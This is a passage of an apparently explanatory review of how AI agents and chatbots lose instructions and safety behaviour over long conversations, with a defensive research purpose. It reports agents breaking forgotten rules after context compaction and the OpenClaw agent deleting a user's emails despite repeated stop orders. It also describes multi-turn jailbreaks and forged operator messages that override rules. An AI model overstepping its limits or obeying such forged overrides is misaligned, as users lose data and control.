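History had less influence in a second simulation, in which the agent orders the queue in an emergency room. The agent is told to put insured patients first, and reports of uninsured patients dying put pressure on that goal. When models continued from a history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. *Inherited Goal Drift* suggests this is because sorting a queue is simpler than trading. The queue also clears as doctors see patients, whereas a bad investment stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. Drift from a prompt isn't always harmful. In this simulation, an agent would have scored badly if it had started to put dying patients first.

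The takeover results matter to operators whenever one model continues another's work. The furniture store, for example, might use a cheap model for routine messages and pass difficult cases to a stronger one along with the full transcript. If the cheap model has been promising refunds that the store doesn't allow, the stronger model may keep promising them, even if it would never have started on its own. The study used only one drifted history for its main takeover test, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

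### When a summary drops the rule

The goal stayed in the context throughout both trading studies. In *Governance Decay*, published in June 2026, Shiyang Chen studied what happens when the text of an instruction disappears. Each test session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, which is given in the conversation rather than the system prompt. The agent does some ordinary work, the software compacts the history, and the user then asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's final tool call and records a violation if, for example, the recipient's address is outside the company.

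The benchmark has nine tasks. Five involve soft policies, which are organization-specific rules found only in the model's context. They restrict outside email, spending, the language of messages, the channel for status reports and the region for deploying software. Four involve hard norms, which a model's training already supports. These forbid deleting a live database, reading out a secret access key, disclosing a customer's Social Security number and switching off security logs.

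Chen ran each task three times with each of seven models in each of seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in all. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation for three of these conditions.

| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
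| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 47 | 0 | 30 |

No model broke a visible rule in 189 attempts, but after a single compaction, 30 percent of episodes ended in a violation. In a larger run with five of the models, the violation rate rose by 37 percentage points (95 percent interval 31 to 43).

DeepSeek committed 16 violations after compaction and 10 with no rule at all, while Kimi committed 16 and 13. Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden task look like ordinary unfinished work while leaving out the rule against it. But each count comes from 27 episodes, so chance could explain both differences.

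To check that the missing rule was responsible, Chen had a language model judge whether each compacted context still contained it. The agents broke the rule in 38 percent of the 315 cases where the summary had dropped it, and in none of the 90 where it had survived. These cases include tests with outside text meant to steer the summary, because anyone who can place text in an agent's context can make such deletions more likely. A majority vote of three other judges on 81 compaction episodes gave nearly the same rates, 40 and 0 percent.

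The two rates also explain the size of the overall effect. Since violations occurred only when the rule was missing,

violation rate = share of contexts without the rule × violation rate without the rule

Summaries dropped the rule in 315 of the 405 cases, or 78 percent, and 0.78 × 38 percent is about 30 percent. The agents' behavior without the rule was not unusual, since models that never received a rule did the forbidden thing 47 percent of the time. Compaction changed how often the agents had the rule to follow.

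### Company rules and built-in norms

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for soft policies and by 6 for hard norms. The largest increases were 67 points for the rule to write only in English and 62 for the ban on outside email. Among the four hard norms, violations rose by 14 points for the ban on deleting a live database and by 10 for the ban on reading out a secret key, and did not rise for the other two.

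This gap arises because training reinforces some rules, while others exist only in the prompt. A model will still refuse to disclose a Social Security number after the instruction is gone, but without the company's $100 cap in its context, it has no reason to refuse a request to buy a $150 item. A safety test that checks only for obviously dangerous actions could therefore show almost no effect from compaction, even if the agent has lost most of its employer's rules.

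In the furniture store example, Dana's instruction not to cancel her order until she confirms is vulnerable because canceling an order is an ordinary action that only her message forbids.

### Deletion, length and the choice of summarizer

A long history could also weaken a rule without deleting it, as Gamage found for some formatting rules. Chen separated the two effects in a test of GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when the rule was visible in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60 percent of the time when a summary left the rule out, and never after Chen put the rule back into the same summary, so deletion was clearly the cause. But 5,900 tokens is short for an agent, so the test doesn't show that a visible rule would hold equally well in a context of 100,000.

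GLM-5.1 had no violations in the main experiment because its summaries tended to keep the rule. Chen showed this by having one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the percentage of violations on the five soft policies, with 15 episodes per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 | 60 |
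| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 | 53 |
| Average | 55 | 38 | 29 | |

GLM broke the rules in 53 percent of cases when it worked from DeepSeek's summary, while even DeepSeek broke them in only 13 percent when it worked from GLM's. Chen concludes that violations depend on the model that summarizes, not on the one that acts. Averages calculated from the table support a weaker claim, that the summarizer matters more but the acting model also matters. Changing the summarizer moves the violation rate from 9 to 60 percent, and changing the acting model moves it from 29 to 55 percent.

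Shorter summaries also lose the rule more often. As Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. The main experiment deliberately used a tight limit, so a product that allows summaries of several hundred words may lose rules less often than the headline figure suggests. But repeated compaction increased violations, from zero to 78 percent over four rounds.

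Only one of the other ways of shortening a history did better. The violation rate was 38 percent when the software kept only the most recent messages, and 36 percent when it built summaries of summaries. The rate was zero when the software kept the oldest and newest messages and cut the middle. This method worked because the rule was in the opening message, so it would not protect a rule that a user gives halfway through a task.

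### Where a rule is written

Chen also placed the same rule in different parts of the context and compacted the history. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and 33 when it came from a tool. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message.

The result for the system message is expected, since the software leaves that message out of compaction. Because these sessions were short, they provide little evidence about whether a system prompt loses influence over a long task. The result does confirm that operators who control the system prompt can protect a rule from deletion simply by putting it there. Users can't write to the system prompt, and text in outside documents doesn't enter it, so rules from either source need another form of protection.

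Software that developers use behaved similarly. With LangMem, a tool that summarizes an agent's history, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95 percent of 20 episodes and GLM-5.1 in 70 percent, although GLM's own summaries had protected against this in the main experiment. An AutoGen component that keeps only recent messages always dropped the rule, and DeepSeek broke it every time.

Compaction left persona drift almost unchanged in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, but a rule it deletes doesn't return unless someone or something puts it back.

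### Constraint pinning

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, does this automatically. The software copies each rule into a separate store that compaction can't alter, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains it. The model needs no further training. A pinned rule takes about 47 tokens, less than 0.5 percent of a 10,000-token history.

With pinning, violations fell to zero in all seven models. The agents also remained useful. They completed 99 percent of permitted test actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the limit, compared with 90 percent when the rule stayed in its original place in the conversation. They still followed the rule when the software pinned it among 15 irrelevant ones.

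Pinning failed most clearly when a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and canceled the rule. Agents then broke the pinned rule 17 percent of the time. Labeling the rule as one that no message could override reduced this to 10 percent. A model receives both the rule and the false cancellation as text in the same context, and it can't reliably identify who wrote each. Chen argues that only a separate operator channel outside that context would solve this problem.

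The software would also have to unpin an instruction as soon as the user lifts it. Dana's instruction should end when she writes "go ahead and cancel it", so a label saying that no message can override it would be wrong. Pinning also requires a rule that the software can quote. If Dana has only made clear over several messages that she is short of money and wants no surprises, there is no single sentence to pin.

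### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, a widely reported accident seemed to show the same failure outside the laboratory. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 (Krebs on Security, 2026), runs on a user's computer and can manage email, files and calendars. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used it for weeks on a small test inbox. She then asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

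The agent began deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut it down. By then it had deleted hundreds of messages, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

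Yue blamed compaction. She said the real inbox was so large that it filled the context, and when the software summarized the history, "it lost my original instruction." This closely fits Chen's results, because the instruction was in a user message and tidying an inbox is a normal, helpful action that only her instruction ruled out. Compaction would also explain the weeks of success, since a small inbox would never have triggered it.

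Nobody appears to have confirmed this account independently, and the news reports rely on Yue's posts. In Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the people who support her explanation are commenters, not investigators with access to the logs. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) lists the event as an AI incident, but its AI-generated summary is based on news coverage and attributes the deletions to the agent ignoring a rule, without mentioning compaction. The entry in the AI Incident Database (2026) is based on a single report.

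Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she said in a post quoted by Windows Central that she might have missed one. Such an instruction could have encouraged the agent to act without waiting. The agent later admitted breaking her rule and saved the rule to its memory file. But she had already reminded it of the rule by then, so the admission doesn't show whether the rule was in its context during the deletions.

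Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. The software may not have passed them to the model while it was busy. Readers quoted by Tom's Hardware pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in command for the plain message "stop", and none of the messages in the screenshot was just that word. The session log would show whether the summary had dropped her instruction and whether the model ever received her orders to stop.

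## Which remedies still work late in a conversation?

Developers and operators can counter erosion by changing the text a model reads, its activations, its training, or the software around it. Most published tests of these remedies stop within about 15 rounds. Several also measure success with the same questions the remedy was written to handle.

### Stating an instruction once or every time

Added text is the easiest remedy to apply because it needs no access to the weights. Gamage recommended restating prohibitions at regular intervals but did not test the advice. *DIAL* (2026) tested a similar approach. Researchers told Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to express a concept such as Shakespearean style, then sent it ten separate requests in one conversation. They did this for 100 concepts, and two judge models scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept.

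When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the average score was 1.44 in the first round, 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth. Without any instruction it was 0.16, so by the tenth round the instruction had almost no effect. When the researchers repeated the instruction in every message, the score in the tenth round was still 1.27.

Most of the loss came between the first and second rounds, which is very fast for gradual fading. The instruction was part of the first request, so the model may have taken it to apply only there. A rule in a system prompt would not have this ambiguity. The test is therefore better evidence that restating an instruction works than that instructions normally lose their effect within ten rounds.

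Repeating the system prompt takes up context. If the prompt has 300 tokens and each round adds 250, repeating it in full every round makes the context grow more than twice as fast, so compaction happens sooner. An operator therefore has reason to send fewer or shorter reminders.

### When to send a reminder and what to put in it

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares several ways of doing this. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models each played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The study includes 1,200 conversations, each with 14 messages per side. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

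The software inserted one of three texts: the full persona description, a fixed two-sentence reminder, or a correction that another model wrote for the situation. It inserted the text either three times per conversation on a fixed schedule or whenever the symptom score had moved more than about four points from its starting value. All groups started with average scores between 26 and 28.

| Inserted text | Timing | Cut in the rate of decline | Final score |
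|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two-sentence reminder | When drift appeared | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full persona | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full persona | When drift appeared | 38% | 12.9 |
| Tailored correction | When drift appeared | 87% | 18.9 |

Every kind of text slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Waiting for drift to appear had no clear advantage over the fixed schedule. It didn't reduce the number of reminders either, because the score crossed the threshold so often that the software typically intervened four or five times with the two standard texts. The full persona did somewhat better than the short reminder, which had no significant effect when the student's symptoms were moderate.

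The 87 percent is less impressive than it looks because the model that wrote the corrections could tailor them to the test. It saw the target and current ratings for each of the 18 items on the scale, and the same scale was then used to measure the result. The method also required five extra models to read the conversation, four to rate it and one to write the corrections.

Each reminder helped only briefly. Over four-message stretches with a reminder, the average score changed by less than a point, while over stretches without one it fell by about five. The software removed each reminder after one reply, which saves space but may explain why the effect did not last. Raising the number of reminders from three to five helped only slightly.

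Starting the reminders earlier might help more. Without reminders, the score fell by about 20 points, and by the study's estimates, roughly 8 of those points were lost before the first reminder could have had any effect.

The software also sent its reminders as user messages that began with the label "System:". A user could type the same label, so a product that relies on such reminders needs a way to distinguish them from imitations.

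### One reminder after a long session

Ding and colleagues tested a reminder in far longer coding sessions. Their "anchor" is a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens, which the software inserts once, between the session and the next question. It states that the model is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about its relationship with the user. It also includes a request for a one-line computer command without an introduction, followed by an example.

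After the anchor, nearly all of the 23 models scored close to the maximum for assistant manner, and the researchers detected no decay over the stretches they tested. But models that had hardly drifted also rose close to the maximum, so the anchor did more than reverse drift.

Ding and colleagues conclude that the anchor resets the model's manner in general, and two controls support this. On four other output formats, the anchor raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, no better than a placebo exchange that had the same structure but didn't mention the persona. On the questions about the model itself, restating the instructions brought scores to the same maximum as the anchor. A short, formal exchange just before a question may be enough to make the next answer short and formal.

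The test questions also favor the anchor. They cover topics such as the model's favorite programming language, right after the anchor states that the model has no such preferences. The near-perfect scores show that a model can follow a fresh instruction after more than a thousand user messages, but they are weaker evidence that its earlier manner has returned.

### Keeping rules apart from the history

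Software can also keep lasting instructions in a fixed place. Constraint pinning does this after compaction, and OpenAI's safety summaries do the same for signs of danger. Hong and colleagues' system keeps lasting instructions in a separate block and relies on a small model to recognize them in the user's messages.

In conversations of more than 60 turns, the system raised the judged quality of replies by Mistral 7B from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10. It also cut the average response time from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds, partly by leaving out unrelated exchanges. In two-round conversations it made no real difference to quality and added 12 percent to the response time, so a benchmark of short chats would have shown only the slowdown.

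The published rule for updating the block only adds instructions. Dana's instruction not to cancel the wardrobe would stay in the block after she withdrew it, and the model would have to work out from the later conversation that it no longer applied. The small model can also miss an instruction, and the software may then drop the message containing it as irrelevant to a later question.

### Setting a floor inside the model

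All these remedies depend on the model giving the added text enough weight. Other methods directly change the model's activations while it generates text. Only people who can run and modify the model can use them, as with split-softmax, which boosts attention to the system prompt.

Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis*, keeps a model near its default persona. At each token, and in several layers, it replaces the activation vector *h* according to

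*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position on it. The threshold τ is the lowest position allowed. If the model is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8), *h* is (1, 3) and the threshold τ is 5. The position is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, which is 2 below the threshold. The formula adds 2*v*, or (1.2, 1.6), which gives (2.2, 4.6). The new position is 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 4.6 = 5. The part of the vector perpendicular to the axis doesn't change.

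Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the positions measured in a large collection of default and role-playing replies. They capped 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. On 1,100 prompts that assigned a harmful character and asked a harmful question, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent. Scores did not fall on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence.

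Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time across the paper's three models. A 60 percent cut would still leave harmful answers about 26 to 35 percent of the time. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on the same prompts and benchmarks, so the result may be somewhat worse on new ones.

The 60 percent figure comes from short jailbreak prompts, where the model leaves its default persona at once. For gradual drift over a long conversation, the only evidence is a few replayed cases. In one, the uncapped Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognized signs of serious distress. The replays kept the user's messages fixed, but a real user would have reacted to the better replies. Ding and colleagues also found that moving Qwen's activations back toward the default after a coding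 session did not restore its manner, which is a reason to doubt that capping can simply undo drift.

Capping may interfere with characters that an operator wants. With capping, Qwen could still play a broker of insider information while steering the user toward ethical alternatives. But none of the four benchmarks measures how well a capped model stays in a role such as Rosa, the gruff cabinetmaker.

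### Holding a written instruction in place

*DIAL* applies nearly the same formula as capping to written instructions. Capping always uses the same direction and threshold, while DIAL adds a small network that computes both for each token from the instruction's text and the model's most recent internal states. DIAL then adjusts the length of the resulting vector.

In the ten-round test, steering alone scored 1.55 in the first round, 1.13 in the second and 0.69 in the tenth. The final score was still far better than the 0.20 for an instruction given once, but steering had lost over half of its effect even though it intervened at every token. Repeating the instruction in every message worked better than steering, and combining the two worked best, scoring 1.62 in the tenth round.

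The network had trained only on single requests. When the researchers added one to four unrelated earlier rounds to half of its training examples, most of the decline disappeared. The retrained network's overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten rounds, while the original network scored 0.75 in the tenth. Training took 12 hours instead of 4 on one graphics processor. The result is unusually direct evidence that a remedy can fail late in a conversation because its training contained no earlier conversation.

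Steering barely slows the model, which keeps 96 to 99 percent of its usual output speed in efficient serving software. But it can make replies less coherent. In a separate test of personas, steering at the same strength lowered the coherence of Ministral 8B's replies from 94 to 45 out of 100, while a written instruction lowered it only to 78.

A method that strengthens any instruction also strengthens harmful ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused to play an evil character when the instruction was in its prompt, but partly adopted the character when researchers supplied it through steering.

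### Training on whole conversations

In single-turn safety training, the harmful request is the entire input, so the model gets no training in refusing after five helpful replies on the same subject or in recognizing a harmful goal that a user has split into harmless-looking questions.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, trained two small versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images as well as text, on conversations of up to ten rounds. The models first learned from 12,934 conversations with safe and helpful replies. They then practiced on 2,000 more with a "tutor", another model that scored each reply and wrote the next attack to exploit its weaknesses. Prewritten attacks can't adapt in this way. The reward for a whole conversation was

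*R* = λ · (lowest reply score) + (1 − λ) · (average reply score)

Suppose nine replies score 1 and one scores 0. A reward based only on the average would be 0.9, just slightly lower than if every reply had scored 1. With λ at 0.5, the reward falls to 0.45.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the larger model (7 billion parameters) passed the safety test. TIS and SaFeR-VLM are earlier safety training methods that use single-turn data.

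| Training | Single requests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 56.2 | 24.7 |
| TIS | 82.5 | 36.7 |
| SaFeR-VLM | 74.5 | 55.2 |
| SaFeR-Steer | 87.9 | 64.9 |

Much of the fall from 82.5 to 36.7, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a collapse of safety in conversation, may come from the scoring. A single reply passes if it gets the top score of 3, and a conversation passes if its replies average at least 2.8. In a conversation of six rounds, which is about the average length, only one reply can fall short, and only by one point. A model with a constant 82.5 percent chance of a top score would get six in a row about 32 percent of the time. The two columns alone therefore can't show decay.

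Comparisons within the second column are fairer. SaFeR-Steer beat the best single-turn method by about 10 points in this model and by 23 in the smaller one. In the smaller model, the researchers also compared similar training on single-turn and multi-turn data. Learning from sample replies raised the pass rate for conversations from 12.6 percent to 21.8 percent with single-turn data and to 41.6 percent with multi-turn data. Adding reinforcement learning then lowered the rate to 17.1 percent with single-turn data but raised it to 55.5 percent with multi-turn data.

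To follow failures over time, Hu and colleagues estimated the share of conversations that had no failure up to round *t*:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

In each round, *n* is the number of conversations that have not yet failed and *d* is the number that fail for the first time. If 10 of 100 conversations fail in the first round and 9 of the remaining 90 fail in the second, the share without a failure after two rounds, *S*(2), is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. For the original models, the *S* curve fell quickly, often below 50 percent within ten rounds. After multi-turn training, it stayed higher on all five test sets for both model sizes, and failures came later or not at all. On SafeMT, a separate benchmark, attacks on the smaller model also succeeded less often after the training at every conversation length tested.

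The training did not reduce the models' single-turn safety or helpfulness, but training with a tutor takes more resources than training on a fixed set of examples. The evidence also comes from only two small models of the same family, with synthetic conversations and an automatic judge. For leading text models, the main public figures come from the developers themselves, such as OpenAI's results for ChatGPT, and do not include failure rates by round.

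Single requests may also be useful training data, as SaFeR-VLM's 55.2 percent suggests. *TRACE* (2026) also trains on single requests, with a modified training objective, and tests the resulting model against multi-turn attacks. It cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which varying a single-turn attack recovered much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks. If that finding holds, part of the problem is how many ways a user can phrase a request, which single-turn training could cover.

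*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that training on math problems spread over several messages also improved multi-turn performance on other ordinary tasks, without harming single-turn performance. It is still an open question whether safety training carries over as well to subjects and conversation lengths that its examples don't cover.

### Session limits and classifiers

Some safeguards keep working even if the model no longer follows a rule, because separate software applies them. None of the experiments above measured how well these safeguards work in long conversations, so the case for them is based mainly on how they operate.

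A session limit ends the conversation after a set number of rounds, as Microsoft's five-round cap did for Bing. The next conversation starts without the earlier examples and pressure, but also without the useful context. Dana would have to explain the cracked wardrobe again, and her instruction not to cancel the order would be lost unless the software carried it over. Earlier signs that she was in danger would be lost too. A persistent attacker can also open a new chat and try again.

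*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) shows how short conversations would have to be if a length limit were the only protection. If each reply is guaranteed to be safe 95 percent of the time, the guarantee for the whole conversation stays above 90 percent for at most two rounds. Keeping it above 90 percent for 50 rounds would require each reply to be safe about 99.8 percent of the time. These are worst-case guarantees, and real conversations may do much better, but a limit long enough to keep a chatbot useful can't make up for a weak model.

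A conversation-level classifier reads the exchange so far and flags dangerous patterns that no single message reveals. The software can then block a reply, switch models or alert a person. The classifier doesn't have to keep up a friendly conversation with the user, so it is less exposed to pressure than the chatbot. But many classifiers are also language models, and a long history could make warning signs harder for them to detect too.

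False alarms are the main drawback of classifiers when the danger is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 150 in every 100,000. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would raise about 143 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so seven of every eight would be false. A gentle response, such as showing a hotline number, may be acceptable at that rate, but ending the conversation would not be.

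### Checks before an action

Software can check an agent's actions before they happen. The furniture store could build its email rule into the program that sends the messages, with a list of permitted addresses. If the assistant tried to write to Dana's insurer, the program would block the email, even if a summary had deleted the rule or a long conversation had weakened it. Chen's benchmark used checks of this kind to count violations after the fact, but the same checks could have blocked the actions.

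Fixed checks work only for rules that a program can test. A program can check whether an address is on the list, but no simple check can decide whether an answer about solvents is too detailed or whether a new delivery date counts as an unwelcome surprise. Fixed checks also block reasonable exceptions. If Dana does want her insurer to have the photos, someone at the store has to send them.

When a rule depends on a user's consent, the software can block the action until the user approves it. For example, it could hold the cancellation of Dana's order until she presses a button, so the safeguard wouldn't depend on the model following her instruction or correctly interpreting "sounds good". Requiring confirmation before bulk deletion would also have protected Summer Yue's inbox, provided the agent could not confirm the deletion itself.

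Requiring approval takes away some of the benefit of an agent that works unattended. A person who has to confirm hundreds of deletions one by one will probably stop reading the requests, and approval then protects very little. Asking only before actions that are hard to undo, or once for a whole batch with a clear list, would keep requests few enough that people take them seriously.

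## How well do tests cover long conversations?

Most published tests of chatbots are short. Many safety tests send a single harmful prompt, and multi-turn tests commonly have three to ten turns, according to Salmani and Lewis. Luz de Araujo and colleagues put the average for role-playing benchmarks at five to ten turns.

Short tests resemble most ordinary chats. The 102-round dialogues in *Persistent Personas?* were longer than 99.99 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT published in 2024. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations would still have up to 10,000 that long.

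However, WildChat is a poor guide to newer kinds of use, such as coding agents. The longest coding session that Ding and colleagues collected had 2,484 user turns, and an agent may take many steps between two user messages. Their small collection shows how long agent work can get, but not how long it usually is. Developers could find the usual length from their logs.

The length of a single chat can also understate how much a person talks to a chatbot. Salmani and Lewis cite the case of a distressed user in Belgium who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot called Eliza for six weeks, which is far more conversation than a ten-turn test covers.

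### What an average hides

Suppose that 1 percent of conversations are long and that the chatbot fails in 20 percent of them, but in only 1 percent of the rest. The overall failure rate is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.19%

An average failure rate across all conversations can hide failures in long ones. Suppose 1 percent of conversations are long, and the model fails in 20 percent of those and 1 percent of short ones. The average failure rate is then 1.19 percent, barely higher than the rate for short conversations alone. If an update doubled the failure rate in long conversations to 40 percent, the average would rise only to 1.39 percent. A random sample of 1,000 conversations wouldn't help much either, since it would include about ten long ones, with about two failures among them.

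Long conversations also account for a larger share of rounds than of conversations. If 1 percent of conversations have 100 rounds each and the rest have 3, the long ones contain 25 percent of all rounds. They also account for 17 percent of the failures. To find this problem, a developer has to sample long conversations deliberately and report their failure rate separately.

### What else changes with length

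A longer test may not measure the effect of length, because other things also change as a conversation grows. Common test designs differ in which of these changes they confound with length.

| Design | Main advantage | What may change along with length |
|---|---|---|
| Two models talk to each other | Cheap to run at any length | The partner's manner, the topic |
| Test question inserted after a long dialogue | Same question at every length | The topic, the model's own earlier replies |
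| Copy of a real session, taken at some point | Realistic content | The kind of work, another model's habits |
| Simulated user | Reacts to what the model writes | Pressure, the model's earlier concessions |
| Fixed script or history | Same messages for every model | The number of rules, the quality of any supplied replies |

Luz de Araujo and colleagues inserted test questions to avoid the influence of a second model, but their results still depended on the topic. They tested how accurately models playing a character followed precise writing rules, such as using at least four different conjunctions. Accuracy declined steadily over a series of everyday requests, but rose and fell without a consistent trend over the same number of interview questions. Most of these changes were not statistically significant, but a researcher who had used only one kind of dialogue could have concluded either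 that accuracy declines with length or that it has no consistent trend.

Simulated users are the most realistic way to test persistence, but that realism makes them a poor way to test the effect of conversation length, because their demands can differ between models. A fixed list of user messages keeps the demands the same, but each model writes its own replies, so the conversation histories soon differ.

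Researchers should report conversation length in both rounds and tokens, because with only one, readers can't tell whether a decline comes from the back-and-forth or from the amount of text.

In any of these designs, a long transcript may also affect the model that judges the replies. Researchers could check this by having the judge score a reply from late in the conversation twice, once with the earlier turns and once without them.

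### Requests that arrive in pieces

A widely reported result shows how easily another cause can be mistaken for an effect of length. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces, including programming, database queries, math problems and summaries. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then gives the numbers in later messages, with at most one piece in each. A small model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

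The 15 models tested, from 2024 and 2025, performed on average 39 percent worse when they got a task in parts than when they got it all at once. This is a relative drop, but The Decoder appears to have subtracted it as percentage points in *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds*, which reports a fall from about 90 to 51 percent. Laban and colleagues give the averages as 90 and 65 percent in their introduction.

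The headline is also misleading because the experiment doesn't show that length is the cause. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm. The researchers also gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 31 tasks split into two to eight pieces. Both models became much less reliable with only two pieces, and splitting further made no major difference. If length were responsible, eight messages should have been clearly worse than two.

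Laban and colleagues trace the problem to how the models handle incomplete requests. Models tended to propose a full solution too early, guess the missing details, and keep relying on their first attempt after the user supplied the real ones. Suppose Dana asks the furniture store's assistant for a replacement wardrobe and only later mentions that her new bedroom has a sloping ceiling. An assistant that has already recommended a tall wardrobe may adjust that recommendation when it should start over.

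The models could still do the tasks, but their results varied far more. The researchers ran every task ten times in each format. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16 percent on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

Another comparison shows how much the earlier exchange lowers scores. In some conversations, the user ended by repeating all the pieces in a single message. The table gives average scores for four of the six task types.

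| Model | All pieces in the first message | Pieces one at a time | One at a time, then all repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

In the first and last columns, the latest message contains all the information. The model still scored 14 to 18 points lower when a piecemeal conversation came first, likely because its earlier wrong answers were still in the context. This fits the evidence that models build on their own previous replies. The drop occurred in conversations of only a few rounds.

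Laban and colleagues also argue that many multi-turn benchmarks are easier than they look, because each turn often brings a new subtask that the model can solve almost independently of the others. Even a test with many turns may therefore never require the model to combine what the user revealed in different messages.

### A null result with little power

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) found no effect of conversation length in a test of emotional intelligence. Eleven people held 200 real conversations with chatbots and recorded how they felt and which replies they preferred. Eleven other models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then read the conversations one turn at a time and tried to predict what the people had recorded. Each model's average score in conversations of up to six rounds was within 1.3 points (out of 100) of its average in longer ones, and none of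 the differences was statistically significant.

The longest conversation had 11 rounds, and 38 of the 200 had more than six. When comparing those 38 conversations with the other 162, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least half a standard deviation, which is fairly large. Lubrano and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a modest difference. People also chose when to stop, so the longer conversations may have differed in ways other than length.

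When the models answered yes-or-no questions about each chatbot reply, such as whether it validated the person's feelings, their accuracy did decline within conversations, from 86.6 percent in the first third to 83.2 percent in the last. Comparing parts of the same conversation is more sensitive because the person and the assigned topic stay the same. But late replies may be harder to classify. The models were also judging someone else's conversation, so neither result shows whether a chatbot's own behavior erodes.

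### What developers report

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the company's policy experts write a description of a user, including the user's goals and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user in a conversation with the model being tested. The conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

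In September 2026, Anthropic published results from the same kind of test for Claude Fable 5.1. The table gives the percentage of single requests or conversations that the model handled acceptably. The last column shows the results with the system prompt Anthropic uses in its chat service, Claude.ai.

| Subject | Single requests, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, Claude.ai prompt |
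|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3 | 60 | 94 |
| Child safety | 99.9 | 84 | 100 |
| Elections | 99.7 | 90 | 88 |

The drop from 99.3 to 60 percent is striking, but repeated chances to fail could explain part of it. If each reply had an independent 0.7 percent chance of being unacceptable, the share of conversations without a failure would fall to 60 percent after *n* replies, where

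0.993ⁿ = 0.60

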